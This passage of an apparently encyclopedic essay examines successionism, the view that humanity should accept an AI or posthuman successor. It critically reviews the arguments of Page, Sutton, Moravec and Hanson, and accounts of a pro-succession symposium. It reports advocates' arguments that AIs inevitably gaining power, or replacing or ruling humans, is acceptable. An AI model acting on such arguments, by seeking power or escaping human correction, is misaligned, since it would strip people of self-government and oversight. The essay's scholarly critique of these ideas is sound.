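# Judging a Successor to Humanity: Whose Standards Count, and Who Bears the Consequences

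## What a successor to humanity would be, and what is in dispute

A successor to humanity is an intelligence, made by people or descended from them, that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future, whether or not any humans survive. Successionism is the view that humanity should welcome such a successor or bring one about. Writers have speculated about this since the nineteenth century, and some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now support the view. Critics object that successionists judge the successor by the wrong standard, and that they are risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. These two complaints are often treated as one.

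The best-known clash over the idea took place in July 2015, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California. After dinner Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, argued with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and then its chief executive. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who spoke to two of the guests for *Ego, fear and money*, report that Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

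The physicist Max Tegmark, who was also there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's account, Page believed that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and do not try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about.

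Other accounts differ from Tegmark's on the date and on what Page said. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) places the argument at a party in 2013 and has Page asking why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable as consciousness in a person. In April 2026 Musk told a jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because Page called him that name (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived. This goes well beyond Tegmark's account, in which Page expects a good outcome. Neither man is a neutral source. Musk's case concerns the purpose for which he and others founded OpenAI, and Tegmark co-founded an institute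 that promotes research on AI safety.

The two men were arguing about two questions. The first is whose standards should be used to judge a successor. The accusation of speciesism concerns this question, because it amounts to saying that Musk's standard is biased towards his own species. The second is who bears the consequences if the judgement is wrong, or if the successor arrives before anyone has made one. Musk's question about confidence concerns this second issue. A person can accept Page's view of standards and still refuse to take the risk, because even if silicon minds can matter as much as people do, the particular machines people build may feel nothing.

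In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander guesses that even Page would side with the humans, and he thinks the reason is the basic rights to life, liberty and property, not how impressive the aliens' minds are. He then adds that aliens who would do such a thing are less superior than they think, which again judges the aliens themselves, by a recognisably human standard. Even Alexander has trouble keeping the question of rights separate from the question of superiority.

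### Four meanings of "successor"

People use the word for at least four different outcomes, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Later humans may come to hold other values without anyone building anything. Our descendants in a thousand years could have bodies like ours but find our morals as strange as we find those of a Bronze Age court.

Humans may also alter themselves or merge with machines, through genetic engineering, brain implants or "uploading" (copying a mind into a computer). Transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the species, hope these methods will keep some version of humanity going. Page predicted a merger, and Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. According to Isaacson, Musk did so partly because he thought AI would be safer as an extension of individual human wills.

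A third possibility is that AIs govern while humans live on, perhaps comfortably. Giving AIs the authority to make most of humanity's important decisions is called handover. It became publicly disputed in 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI systems, as Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports.

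Lastly, AIs could remain after humans are gone, and this could happen in very different ways. In Astral Codex Ten's hopeful story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or quietly die out. In the grim one, a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips, leaving no conscious beings.

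An argument for one of these outcomes usually depends on a fact that doesn't hold for another. For example, someone might argue that every generation gives way to children with different values, that parents have no right to prevent this, and that humanity therefore has no right to prevent a takeover by AIs. We can assume that human heirs will feel, love and suffer, because every generation so far has done so, but AIs have no such record. Alexander points out that consciousness might accompany only a small subset of the useful ways of processing information, and that music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. The comparison also ignores how the change happens, since children mostly wait for their turn instead of taking over.

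The case for altering oneself rests on a benefit to the person who changes, such as a longer life or a better memory, so that person has to survive the change. If she dies and an AI takes her place, she has gained nothing, and an argument for the replacement has to appeal to something else, such as the total amount of well-being in the world. A merger also might not last. Alexander notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with minds in general, people who agreed to merge with AI would in effect have agreed to be replaced by it soon afterward. One board game is weak evidence for that, since winning is the only thing that counts in chess.

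Government by AIs needs a different defence. Its supporters can argue that AIs would make better decisions for people, but that argument doesn't apply if there are no people left to decide for. Similarly, the badness of extinction is no reason to oppose rule by kindly AIs under whom everyone survives. Someone who objects to such rule has to argue from the value of people governing themselves.

Another argument is that humanity must end some day anyway. The critic Adam Kirsch, in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), found this "logic of impermanence" hard to refute. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis, answers that every individual must die too, and nobody thinks this alone justifies suicide or homicide. The reply seems right, because the fact that a species will eventually die out or evolve into another has no bearing on whether anyone may end it now.

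Part of the trouble is the word "humanity". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, many transhumanists and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) use it to include any "posthuman" descendants with capacities such as consciousness. By that definition, our species could vanish without "human extinction" occurring. The essay treats this usage as a deliberate trick, but even if it is innocent, two people can both promise to prevent human extinction and mean opposite things. The essay also classes Musk as an extinctionist, arguing that merging brains with AI leads to a world in which ordinary humans are marginal or absent. That is less convincing, because it puts someone who chooses an implant in the same category as someone whom an AI kills. Kirsch's book also pairs transhumanists with environmentalists who would welcome our disappearance, but Ćirković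 (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false.

### Four standards for judging one

Anyone who calls a successor better or worse than humanity is using some measure, whether or not they name it. There are four candidates.

Present human standards are the values people hold now, with all their disagreements. Idealised human values are the ones people would hold if they knew more and reflected better. This standard allows that we may be mistaken about some things, as earlier societies were about slavery, but nobody has done this reflection, so anyone who appeals to it is partly guessing. The successor's own standards are the values by which it would judge itself and its world. The fourth candidate comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone, human or not, thinks of them. If moral realism is correct,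 some standards hold for any mind, and humans and their successor could both get them wrong.

The same successors could be judged better or worse depending on the standard used. Imagine successors that do not grieve. When one of them is destroyed, the others register the loss, divide up its work and carry on untroubled. Most people today would think something was missing, because we take grief to be part of loving someone. The successors would see an improvement on a species whose members could spend months unable to function. People who had reflected for longer might disagree with both, and want to keep grief but not the kind that ruins the mourner's life. If there are moral truths that hold for any mind, all of them may be wrong. For example, if only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, a world without the pain of grief would be better in that respect, even if many thoughtful people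 regretted the change.

Human standards need not favour humans. They are human because humans hold them, and many humans care about other animals for the animals' own sake. Someone could judge entirely by present human values and still agree with Page that what a mind is made of makes no moral difference. Musk's answer in Isaacson, "I am pro-human", expresses loyalty to a group, and a person can have or lack that loyalty under any of the four standards. So even a justified charge of speciesism does not settle which standard to use.

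### From Butler to the New York symposium

The idea of a successor to humanity is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin and later became known as a novelist. Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest types of "mechanical life". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on evolution and mechanisation in the nineteenth century, recounts his observation that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants. He concluded, in a passage reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)*, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans would become the inferior race. The machines would surpass us in self-control as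 well as power, free of jealousy and avarice, and would embody "all that the best and wisest man can ever dare to aim at". However much of this he meant as satire, Butler ranked the machines above us by human standards and still took humanity's side, ending the letter with a call to destroy every machine. The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), instead imagined altered humans, brains that would keep their mechanical bodies in repair, link up with one another and leave for space. He thought unaltered humans might stay behind on Earth as if in a well-run zoo, without knowing that anyone was watching them.

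With the roboticist Hans Moravec, the heirs became machines in their own right. Tegmark credits Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) with inspiring a whole generation. In a 1989 article quoted by Truthdig, Moravec announced, cheerfully by his own account, that humanity had entered its last hundred years, and suggested ways to speed up the process. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. Both men used the word "children", which invites us to feel about machines as we feel about later humans, and that is the step that needs an argument. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method of training AI by reward, has since argued that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon launched effective accelerationism, or "e/acc",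 a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. The movement listed human flourishing among its core values in one issue of its newsletter, but declared in another that it "isn't human-centric". When asked in December 2022 whether the consciousness he wanted to preserve had to be human, Verdon said it did not.

By September 2025 the view had enough of a following to fill an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, called it "Worthy Successor", a title he had already used for a gathering near San Francisco. An excerpt from *Wired*'s report, posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives his definition of the term as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, and not humanity, decide the future of life.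 Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool for people, and Faggella remarked that this was probably the only room in the country where most would disagree.

Vox's reporter, who could name only the keynote speakers, judged that the view is no longer fringe. The guest list partly supports this, because it shows that people inside the leading companies are willing to hear the case, but it doesn't show how many of them accept it. The guests also hoped for different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging humans with AI and expected that only a select group would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live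 on in them.

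## The case for accepting a successor without judging it

Somebody has to judge whether a successor is "worthy" in Faggella's sense, but Richard Sutton would accept one without that judgment. He thinks succession will happen whatever anyone decides, and that people should view it positively even though they can't yet know what the successor will be like. He made this case in September 2025 at the end of *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that was mostly about why he considers today's chatbots a dead end. He first argues in four steps that succession will happen, then gives separate reasons for welcoming it.

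### Four steps to inevitability

The prediction goes like this:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than ours.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

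Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepts all four steps of the argument and its conclusion, so he never tests them in the interview.

The first step is true today. But governments can stop something together without agreeing about much else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries on both sides of the Cold War agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement on superintelligence would be harder to reach, because those chemicals had substitutes and no country could hope to dominate the others by making more of them. Still, Sutton's argument depends on the claim that humanity will never manage such an agreement, and the lack of a world government doesn't establish that.

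The second step is probably safe, but only because it has no date. If the work takes two hundred years, people have that long to decide what they want from it. Even if an outcome is certain in the long run, people can still have a great deal of control over when it happens and what form it takes.

Whether AI research stops at human level depends on what people choose to build as well as on what is possible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collects arguments about AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest argues that narrow systems can solve the valuable problems, so nobody needs to create a superintelligence and companies can decide not to. That is possible, but a company that expects its rivals to build one has a strong reason to do so too.

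The last step, from intelligence to power, is the weakest. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a machine could be extremely intelligent and want very little. Sutton also says that the reward a learning system pursues is arbitrary. His examples are winning in chess and, for a squirrel, perhaps something to do with nuts. He therefore needs another premise. He could say that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers, so intelligent systems will seek these whatever else they want. Or he could appeal to competition, since if even a few AIs seek power, those few may end up with most of it. Both ideas are plausible, but people can influence the outcome through the goals they build in and the systems they allow to compete.

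Human experience offers mixed evidence on whether greater intelligence leads to dominance. We dominate chimpanzees largely because we are more intelligent. Among humans, though, the most intelligent people seldom rule, and a prime minister can employ dozens of advisers who are brighter than she is without losing her job to them. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would treat us more as we treat chimpanzees or more as advisers treat a prime minister.

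Sutton also describes AIs as designed, which makes his fourth step harder to defend. Five of the speakers Koçak and colleagues studied argue that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, and that AIs need not have it because people design them. If they are right, designers could leave power-seeking out of machines.

Even if all four steps hold, the prediction would be just as true in a world where most people have chosen to improve their memories as in a world of machines with no people.

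### From "it will happen" to "we should accept it"

Sutton tells Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so he isn't claiming that whatever is inevitable must be good. He is asking how we should feel about it, which assumes that nobody can refuse it. On that assumption, we can decide only what attitude to take, and a hopeful attitude seems more sensible than a gloomy one.

Part of this case rests on the sound principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If people can't prevent succession, they have no duty to prevent it, but that doesn't give them a reason to be glad of it. The principle also applies only to what is really impossible. If some successor is bound to come but people can still affect which one, they have good reason to judge the candidates. Patel's example is Russia in the early twentieth century. Someone who thought the tsar was ruining the country and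 wanted change should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. The same is true of someone who was certain the tsar would fall.

Other writers argue more boldly from inevitability. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. A prediction like this can help make itself true, because researchers who believe that somebody will build a superintelligence anyway have less reason to hold back.

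Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, then acting as though they had shown that the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes are good. Sutton's four steps support at most the claim that some form of succession may happen. To argue that it may be desirable, he has to rely on his reasons for welcoming a successor.

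### Sutton's reasons for welcoming it

One of Sutton's reasons is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He then asks us to take the universe's point of view. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, meaning they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, as people do when they have children. AIs, by contrast, are designed, and they will be able to design further AIs. He calls this "age of design" one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of starting it.

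By his own account, today's AI hardly belongs to that age. Earlier in the interview he complains that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are so complex that nobody knows what information has gone into them. Their makers can copy them perfectly without understanding them, which fits his definition of replication. He could answer that these models are a dead end and that better systems will follow principles we understand, but the systems he favours would learn from their own experience, and someone can understand how a machine learns without knowing what it has learned or will do.

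A bigger problem is that Sutton's argument from design applies equally to every artificial successor, including a paperclip maximizer. It is also hard to see why a later stage of the universe should be better. Nobody thinks a burnt-out star is an improvement on a shining one because it came later. Vox's reporter objects to the cosmic viewpoint itself, arguing that value is always value to someone. Moral realists would dispute that, but even if they are right, Sutton would still have to show that the moral truths favour designed minds, and he can't show that from the order in which things appeared.

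Sutton's next reason is humanity's record. He tells Patel that we may be the best thing there has been so far, but that the present situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He adds that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or how states behave. Faggella titled his own podcast interview with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Past moral errors are a reason for humility about our values, but they don't show that a successor will do better. If ordinary people have too little influence, the obvious remedy is to give them more.

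Finally, Sutton warns against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because we were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something else and conflict follows. He would rather people worked on goals within their reach, such as their own lives and families. He has a point, since plans for the next million years are likely to be foolish. But someone who objects to being killed or ruled by machines isn't planning the next million years, and she can't look after her family if the machines take their home. The charge of aggression also applies to those who build the successor, because they would be deciding the future for everyone else.

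Sutton is more cautious on behalf of AIs. Shortly before discussing succession, he imagines a digital mind that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back. He warns that this could destroy the mind, because the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that would take it over. He doesn't accuse the digital mind of entitlement for wanting to stay as it is. A civilisation has the same reason to be careful about giving power to something whose goals it can't see, even though it isn't a single mind.

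### Are AIs our children?

Much of the appeal of Sutton's view comes from comparing AIs to our children. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. Moravec, in a passage that Kulveit quotes, was less alarmed than others because he saw future machines as our "mind children", built in our image and likeness. The economist Robin Hanson argues that descendants have always had different values from their ancestors, and would continue to without AI. He concludes that anyone who objects to AIs merely for having different values from ours should also object to their own distant descendants.

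Hanson has a point, because difference alone doesn't make a successor bad. Most of us are glad not to share the values of ancestors who kept slaves. But kinship isn't enough to make a successor good. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton didn't answer directly and instead talked about how little influence most people have. If we can choose whether to regard AIs as kin, as he suggests, kinship is an even weaker reason to trust them, because calling a machine our child doesn't change what it will do.

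The comparison also leaves out most of what makes us confident about children, which is that they share much of their parents' nature. In Sutton's terms, an animal's reward is to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Parents and children have similar bodies and brains, so they mostly enjoy and suffer from the same things, whereas an AI's reward can be anything.

Upbringing is more complicated. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Moravec's "image and likeness" is partly true of them. But Sutton wants machines that learn from experience rather than from people. His model is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed its predecessor at the board game Go after its makers stopped supplying human knowledge of the game. The successors he hopes for would therefore inherit less from us than the chatbots he dismisses. He thinks that children, too, learn mainly by trying things out and hardly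 at all by imitation. Even if he is right, they do so among people who feed them, talk to them and stop them from hitting each other.

The speed of the change matters too. Human generations overlap for decades, which gives the old time to argue with the young. Sutton himself notes that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas one AI could learn something and pass it on by copying. Hanson could reply that if we can accept that people a thousand years from now will have values we would hate, we should accept the same change in ten years. One answer is that nobody has to live through the whole of a slow change, and each generation can reject the parts it finds harmful. In a fast change, people alive now would have to live under values they hate, with little time to correct anything.

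Besides, parents do judge how their children turn out. A father can love a son who has become a murderer and still want him in prison. In another remark Kulveit quotes, Sutton says that we guide and teach our children before they "grow into their own beings". Guiding a child requires some idea of what it would mean for the child to go wrong. Kulveit also observes that most people want their own children to inherit the future. A mother who considers AIs her offspring still has to ask what they would do to the children she already has.

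### What "voluntary" would require

Patel said that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career, but they rightly try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm, and people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that perhaps change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

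He didn't say whose agreement he had in mind, and each possible answer creates a problem for his case. If everyone must agree, a single refusal makes succession wrong, and billions of people would refuse. If a majority or its representatives can agree for the rest, humanity needs a way to make a common decision, and he says in the first of his four steps that it has none. The same division that is supposed to make succession inevitable would also keep humanity from consenting to it, which makes it very likely that someone will impose it.

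Perhaps Sutton means that each person should be free to choose. One person gets an implant, another leaves her business to an AI, a third does neither, and succession is the combined result of these choices. This fits his preference for local goals. But according to the fourth step of his argument, the most intelligent will gain the resources and power, so the person who declined would lose her influence because of other people's choices, even if nobody forced her to take part.

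Sutton could keep the principle and admit that the succession he predicts will probably break it. He would then have a reason to regret that succession, and to slow it down or change its course where he can, rather than ask people to be proud of it. If he dropped the principle instead, he would have no answer to someone who asks what is wrong with replacing people by force. Either way, he has used a standard that humans hold now to say which successions are better than others. He was already doing this when he called the present situation bad and the new age something to be proud of.

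### How common the view is

Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence of how many would welcome a successor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A respondent who expects extinction and looks forward to it would give the same answer as one who dreads it. The survey also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be "on humanity", so respondents could not say that the result would be bad for humanity but good overall. A later survey in the same series again covered how good or bad the consequences may be, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

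People can also be unworried about a takeover without approving of one. One researcher quoted in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* isn't worried about a superintelligence going rogue, because he is troubled instead by how people use much more "stupid" AI. He evidently doesn't expect a takeover, but we can't infer from that whether he would like one.

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues is more relevant to the question. They used three language models to find arguments about AI's risks in almost 500 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and to break each argument into a chain of premises and a conclusion. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. One group of chains, about whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor, included 20 optimistic chains and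 16 pessimistic ones.

Not all of those 20 chains support succession. In six of them, AI saves humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases rather than replacing it. In another six, the speakers take comfort in the thought that machines could carry life or human knowledge beyond the Earth even if people here died out. Two chains on the pessimistic side contain much the same forecast, that machines will outlast biological humans, but the speakers find it gloomy.

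The study finds that disagreements about existential risk are mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Values account for only about 11 per cent of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. Succession may be partly an exception, since some speakers expect the same future but feel differently about it. However, the numbers are very small, and they count arguments rather than people. The guests on one podcast also aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, so the study can't be used to estimate what percentage of researchers hold a given view.

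### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit suggests that successionism might spread whether or not it is true, because ideas often catch on when they relieve a tension between other things people believe. Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet they are helping to build it, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. They may also grieve at the thought that machines will make human abilities obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. Successionism eases all of this at once by letting them believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good even if humans have no place in it.

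Such an ideology can arise without anyone designing it, because people recombine existing ideas and repeat the combinations that soothe best. Kulveit lists several of these ideas, including contempt for humanity, opposition to prejudice extended to machines, the image of AIs as our children, and stories of inevitable progress. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AI development, and to grow as machines approach human abilities.

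Staff from leading AI companies attended the New York symposium, which fits this prediction but supports it only weakly, because people who find the idea of a successor attractive may be more likely to go into AI in the first place. Sutton works at a company that is trying to build AI with general abilities, so he has the builder's motive for finding succession acceptable. But he told Patel that he has been content to disagree with his field for decades, so he doesn't seem anxious to join the winning side.

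Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he doesn't offer his theory of why people believe it as proof, and he puts his counter-arguments in a separate appendix. He is right to separate them, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. A patient may trust her doctor's good news because she can't bear the alternative, and the news may still be correct. The fear of AI can be explained in similar ways. In the podcast study, one speaker attributes it to the status anxiety of men who are used to being the cleverest person in the room, and two others blame a century of films and novels about robots. If such explanations could refute successionism, they would refute the fear of AI too.

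How much weight we give to other people's beliefs should depend on why they hold them. If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, the number of them who favour it is no evidence that it is good.

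## Whether present human values are a fit measure of progress

The obvious standard for judging whether a successor would be good is the values people hold now. Sutton distrusts that standard because of humanity's record, and there is a serious argument for doing so. People in the past were badly wrong about morality but sure they were right, and we are probably no different. If so, our values could be as unfit for judging a successor as a Roman slave-owner's would be for judging the twenty-first century.

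### The argument from past error

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that we, like past societies, probably have grave moral blind spots. Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it is serious, happens on a large scale and involves many members of a society, as slavery did. In nearly every past society we know of, people did something comparable, such as persecuting each other over race, sex or religion, starting needless wars, or routinely torturing prisoners. Many of them believed they were doing right, so our own clear conscience doesn't show that we are innocent. We can see how far we have improved on our ancestors, but not how much our descendants will condemn.

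Williams's best example is the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had given up human sacrifice. They were right to be pleased about that, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams accepts that some generation may one day get everything right. But he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

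We are probably less likely than the Romans to make some errors, because we have a free press and universities, and many of the people whom earlier societies ignored can now vote and complain. But these safeguards help only victims who can speak, which leaves out animals and people who haven't been born yet.

Williams has another argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen independent beliefs, such as that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, or that her country's imprisonment of so many people is not one. The chance that she is right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so she is more likely than not to be wrong about at least one. Williams thinks the risk is higher, because the full list of possible mistakes is longer and some of them exclude each other, as courts can't punish the same criminals both too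 harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen mistakes excluded one another, the chance that she had made one of them would be 75 per cent. If her beliefs all rested on the same foundation, so that they were either all right or all wrong, it would be only 5 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, she should expect less than one mistake among her fifteen beliefs. A set of values with one terrible error can still be right about nearly everything else, and may be good enough for telling a decent successor from a paperclip maximizer.

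We can also know that we have probably made a mistake without knowing where it is. Williams illustrates this with the question of who has moral standing, meaning whose interests count for their own sake. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as we are, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, killing a hundred million of them a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs count, American culture may be pressing about a million women a year to disrupt their lives needlessly by continuing accidental pregnancies. A successor that disagreed with us about any of this might be correcting our error or making a worse one.

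### Minds that our ethics was not made for

Williams is concerned with practices we already have. A successor would be new, and our values might fail when we use them to judge it, even if we had made no mistakes before. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, points out that human ethics developed when people knew of only one species with language and a sophisticated culture. In humans, the capacities for pleasure and suffering, for reasoning, and for friendship and art occur together, so nobody has had to decide which of them matters most. An AI might reason as well as we do but feel almost nothing, or feel intense pleasure but be unable to plan.

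Schwitzgebel also imagines a mind that divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges back into one on Wednesday. "One person, one vote" works only because people don't divide, so it would fail for such a mind. If every copy has a vote, the mind can swing an election by dividing at the right moment. If the copies share one vote, those that would prefer to go on living separately have almost no say.

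He suspects that a couple of centuries of dealing with such minds could make the mainstream values of today's English-speaking world seem as quaint as Aristotle's physics does after Einstein. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support a complete break with the past. Einstein's theory gives almost the same answer as Newton's for a thrown ball, and physicists would have rejected it if it didn't. An ethics that could cope with strange minds should likewise agree with ours about most ordinary cases, such as whether it is wrong to kill a family for their house.

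The comparison is weaker in another respect, because it isn't clear what could test ethical views as measurements tested theories in physics. The measurements that showed the old theories were wrong came out the same whatever anyone hoped. Schwitzgebel hopes that ethics will adapt as physics did, but he expects the road to be "weird, bumpy, and probably tragic".

### Calling something an error already uses a standard

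Anyone who says the Romans were wrong to keep slaves is judging them by a standard that we hold. If our values were too unreliable to judge anything, we couldn't use them to show that the Romans were wrong, and we would have no record of moral error to argue from. Past errors can therefore only be a reason to correct our values rather than drop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, similarly argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that people always abandon an old rule for the sake of some higher one. If they gave up all their rules together, he says, they would have no way to tell improvement from decay. Moral reformers have usually challenged old rules by appealing to higher ones. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, condemned it by appealing to the principles of the Declaration of Independence,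 which his audience already claimed to believe.

A sceptic could answer that she is only borrowing our values for the sake of argument. By those values, nearly everyone in history has been badly wrong, so human moral judgement is unreliable, including the judgement she borrowed. This is a fair way to argue, but it leaves her with no standard by which to claim that a successor would be better than us.

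Williams considers whether a society that fears it is doing wrong should do as little as possible, or even let itself go extinct. He rejects this because some of our wrongs may be failures to help, and people who have stopped acting can't put those right or learn anything. He would rather have a society that makes quick intellectual progress and can easily change course when it discovers a mistake. As a warning, he describes the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but which the states did not ratify. A successor that nobody could correct would carry the same danger of making a wrong hard to undo, on a far larger scale, however good its values seemed to the people who built it.

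### What separates progress from change

We can correct our values only if some changes are improvements and others are not. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe several kinds of improvement. People may live up to sound principles more faithfully, stop condemning harmless things such as lending money at interest, or recognise the moral standing of those they used to exclude, including slaves, foreigners and some animals. Buchanan and Powell focus mostly on this widening of concern, which they call inclusivity. They don't think it is inevitable, because in their view people tend to be inclusive when they feel secure and return to narrower loyalties when outsiders seem threatening.

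By this measure Page had a point, because concern for digital minds that can suffer would continue what the opponents of slavery and cruelty to animals began. But a successor that cared about every kind of machine and left humans out would fall short by the same measure.

Extending moral concern to more kinds of beings isn't always progress. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire that threatens six robots in one room and five people in another, with time to save only one group. Someone who counts the robots as equals should save the robots. If the robots turn out not to be conscious, five people will have died for nothing. Including new beings is progress only if they have the qualities that make a being matter morally. To decide whether they do, we need facts about them and a view about which facts are important.

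It also matters how a change comes about. If a virus left everyone too tired to fight, there would be less violence, but nobody would have learned anything, and the violence would return when people recovered. Abolitionists gave reasons for ending slavery, and someone who accepted them could explain why she would not go back to supporting it. Value drift, in which values change without anyone choosing the change or having good reason for it, might reach the same result by luck and later reverse it. So if a successor's values differ from ours, we should ask what caused the difference. We would have a reason to listen if the successor had discovered that some animal suffers far more than we thought, but not if the difference came from an accident in the way a company trained it.

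### What a successor could know that we don't

Whether a successor could know better depends on what moral claims are about. Philosophers call this subject metaethics, and its main theories have different implications for the question.

If moral realism is true, a successor could be right about ethics where we are wrong, just as it could know more chemistry than we do. Williams assumes realism and addresses his article to other realists. But the successor's intelligence would do us good only if it led the successor to the moral truth and the successor acted on it.

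Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, describes an outlook he calls deep atheism, which distrusts intelligence on its own as well as God and nature. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay that discusses his work, summarises his doubts about moral realism. On the most popular version of realism, moral truths lie outside nature, and we can only guess at them using intuitions that nature gave us. A more intelligent being would be guessing too, perhaps from stranger intuitions. A more ambitious version, which Carlsmith finds implausible, holds that reason puts us in touch with moral truth, so any sufficiently intelligent beings should come to agree about it.

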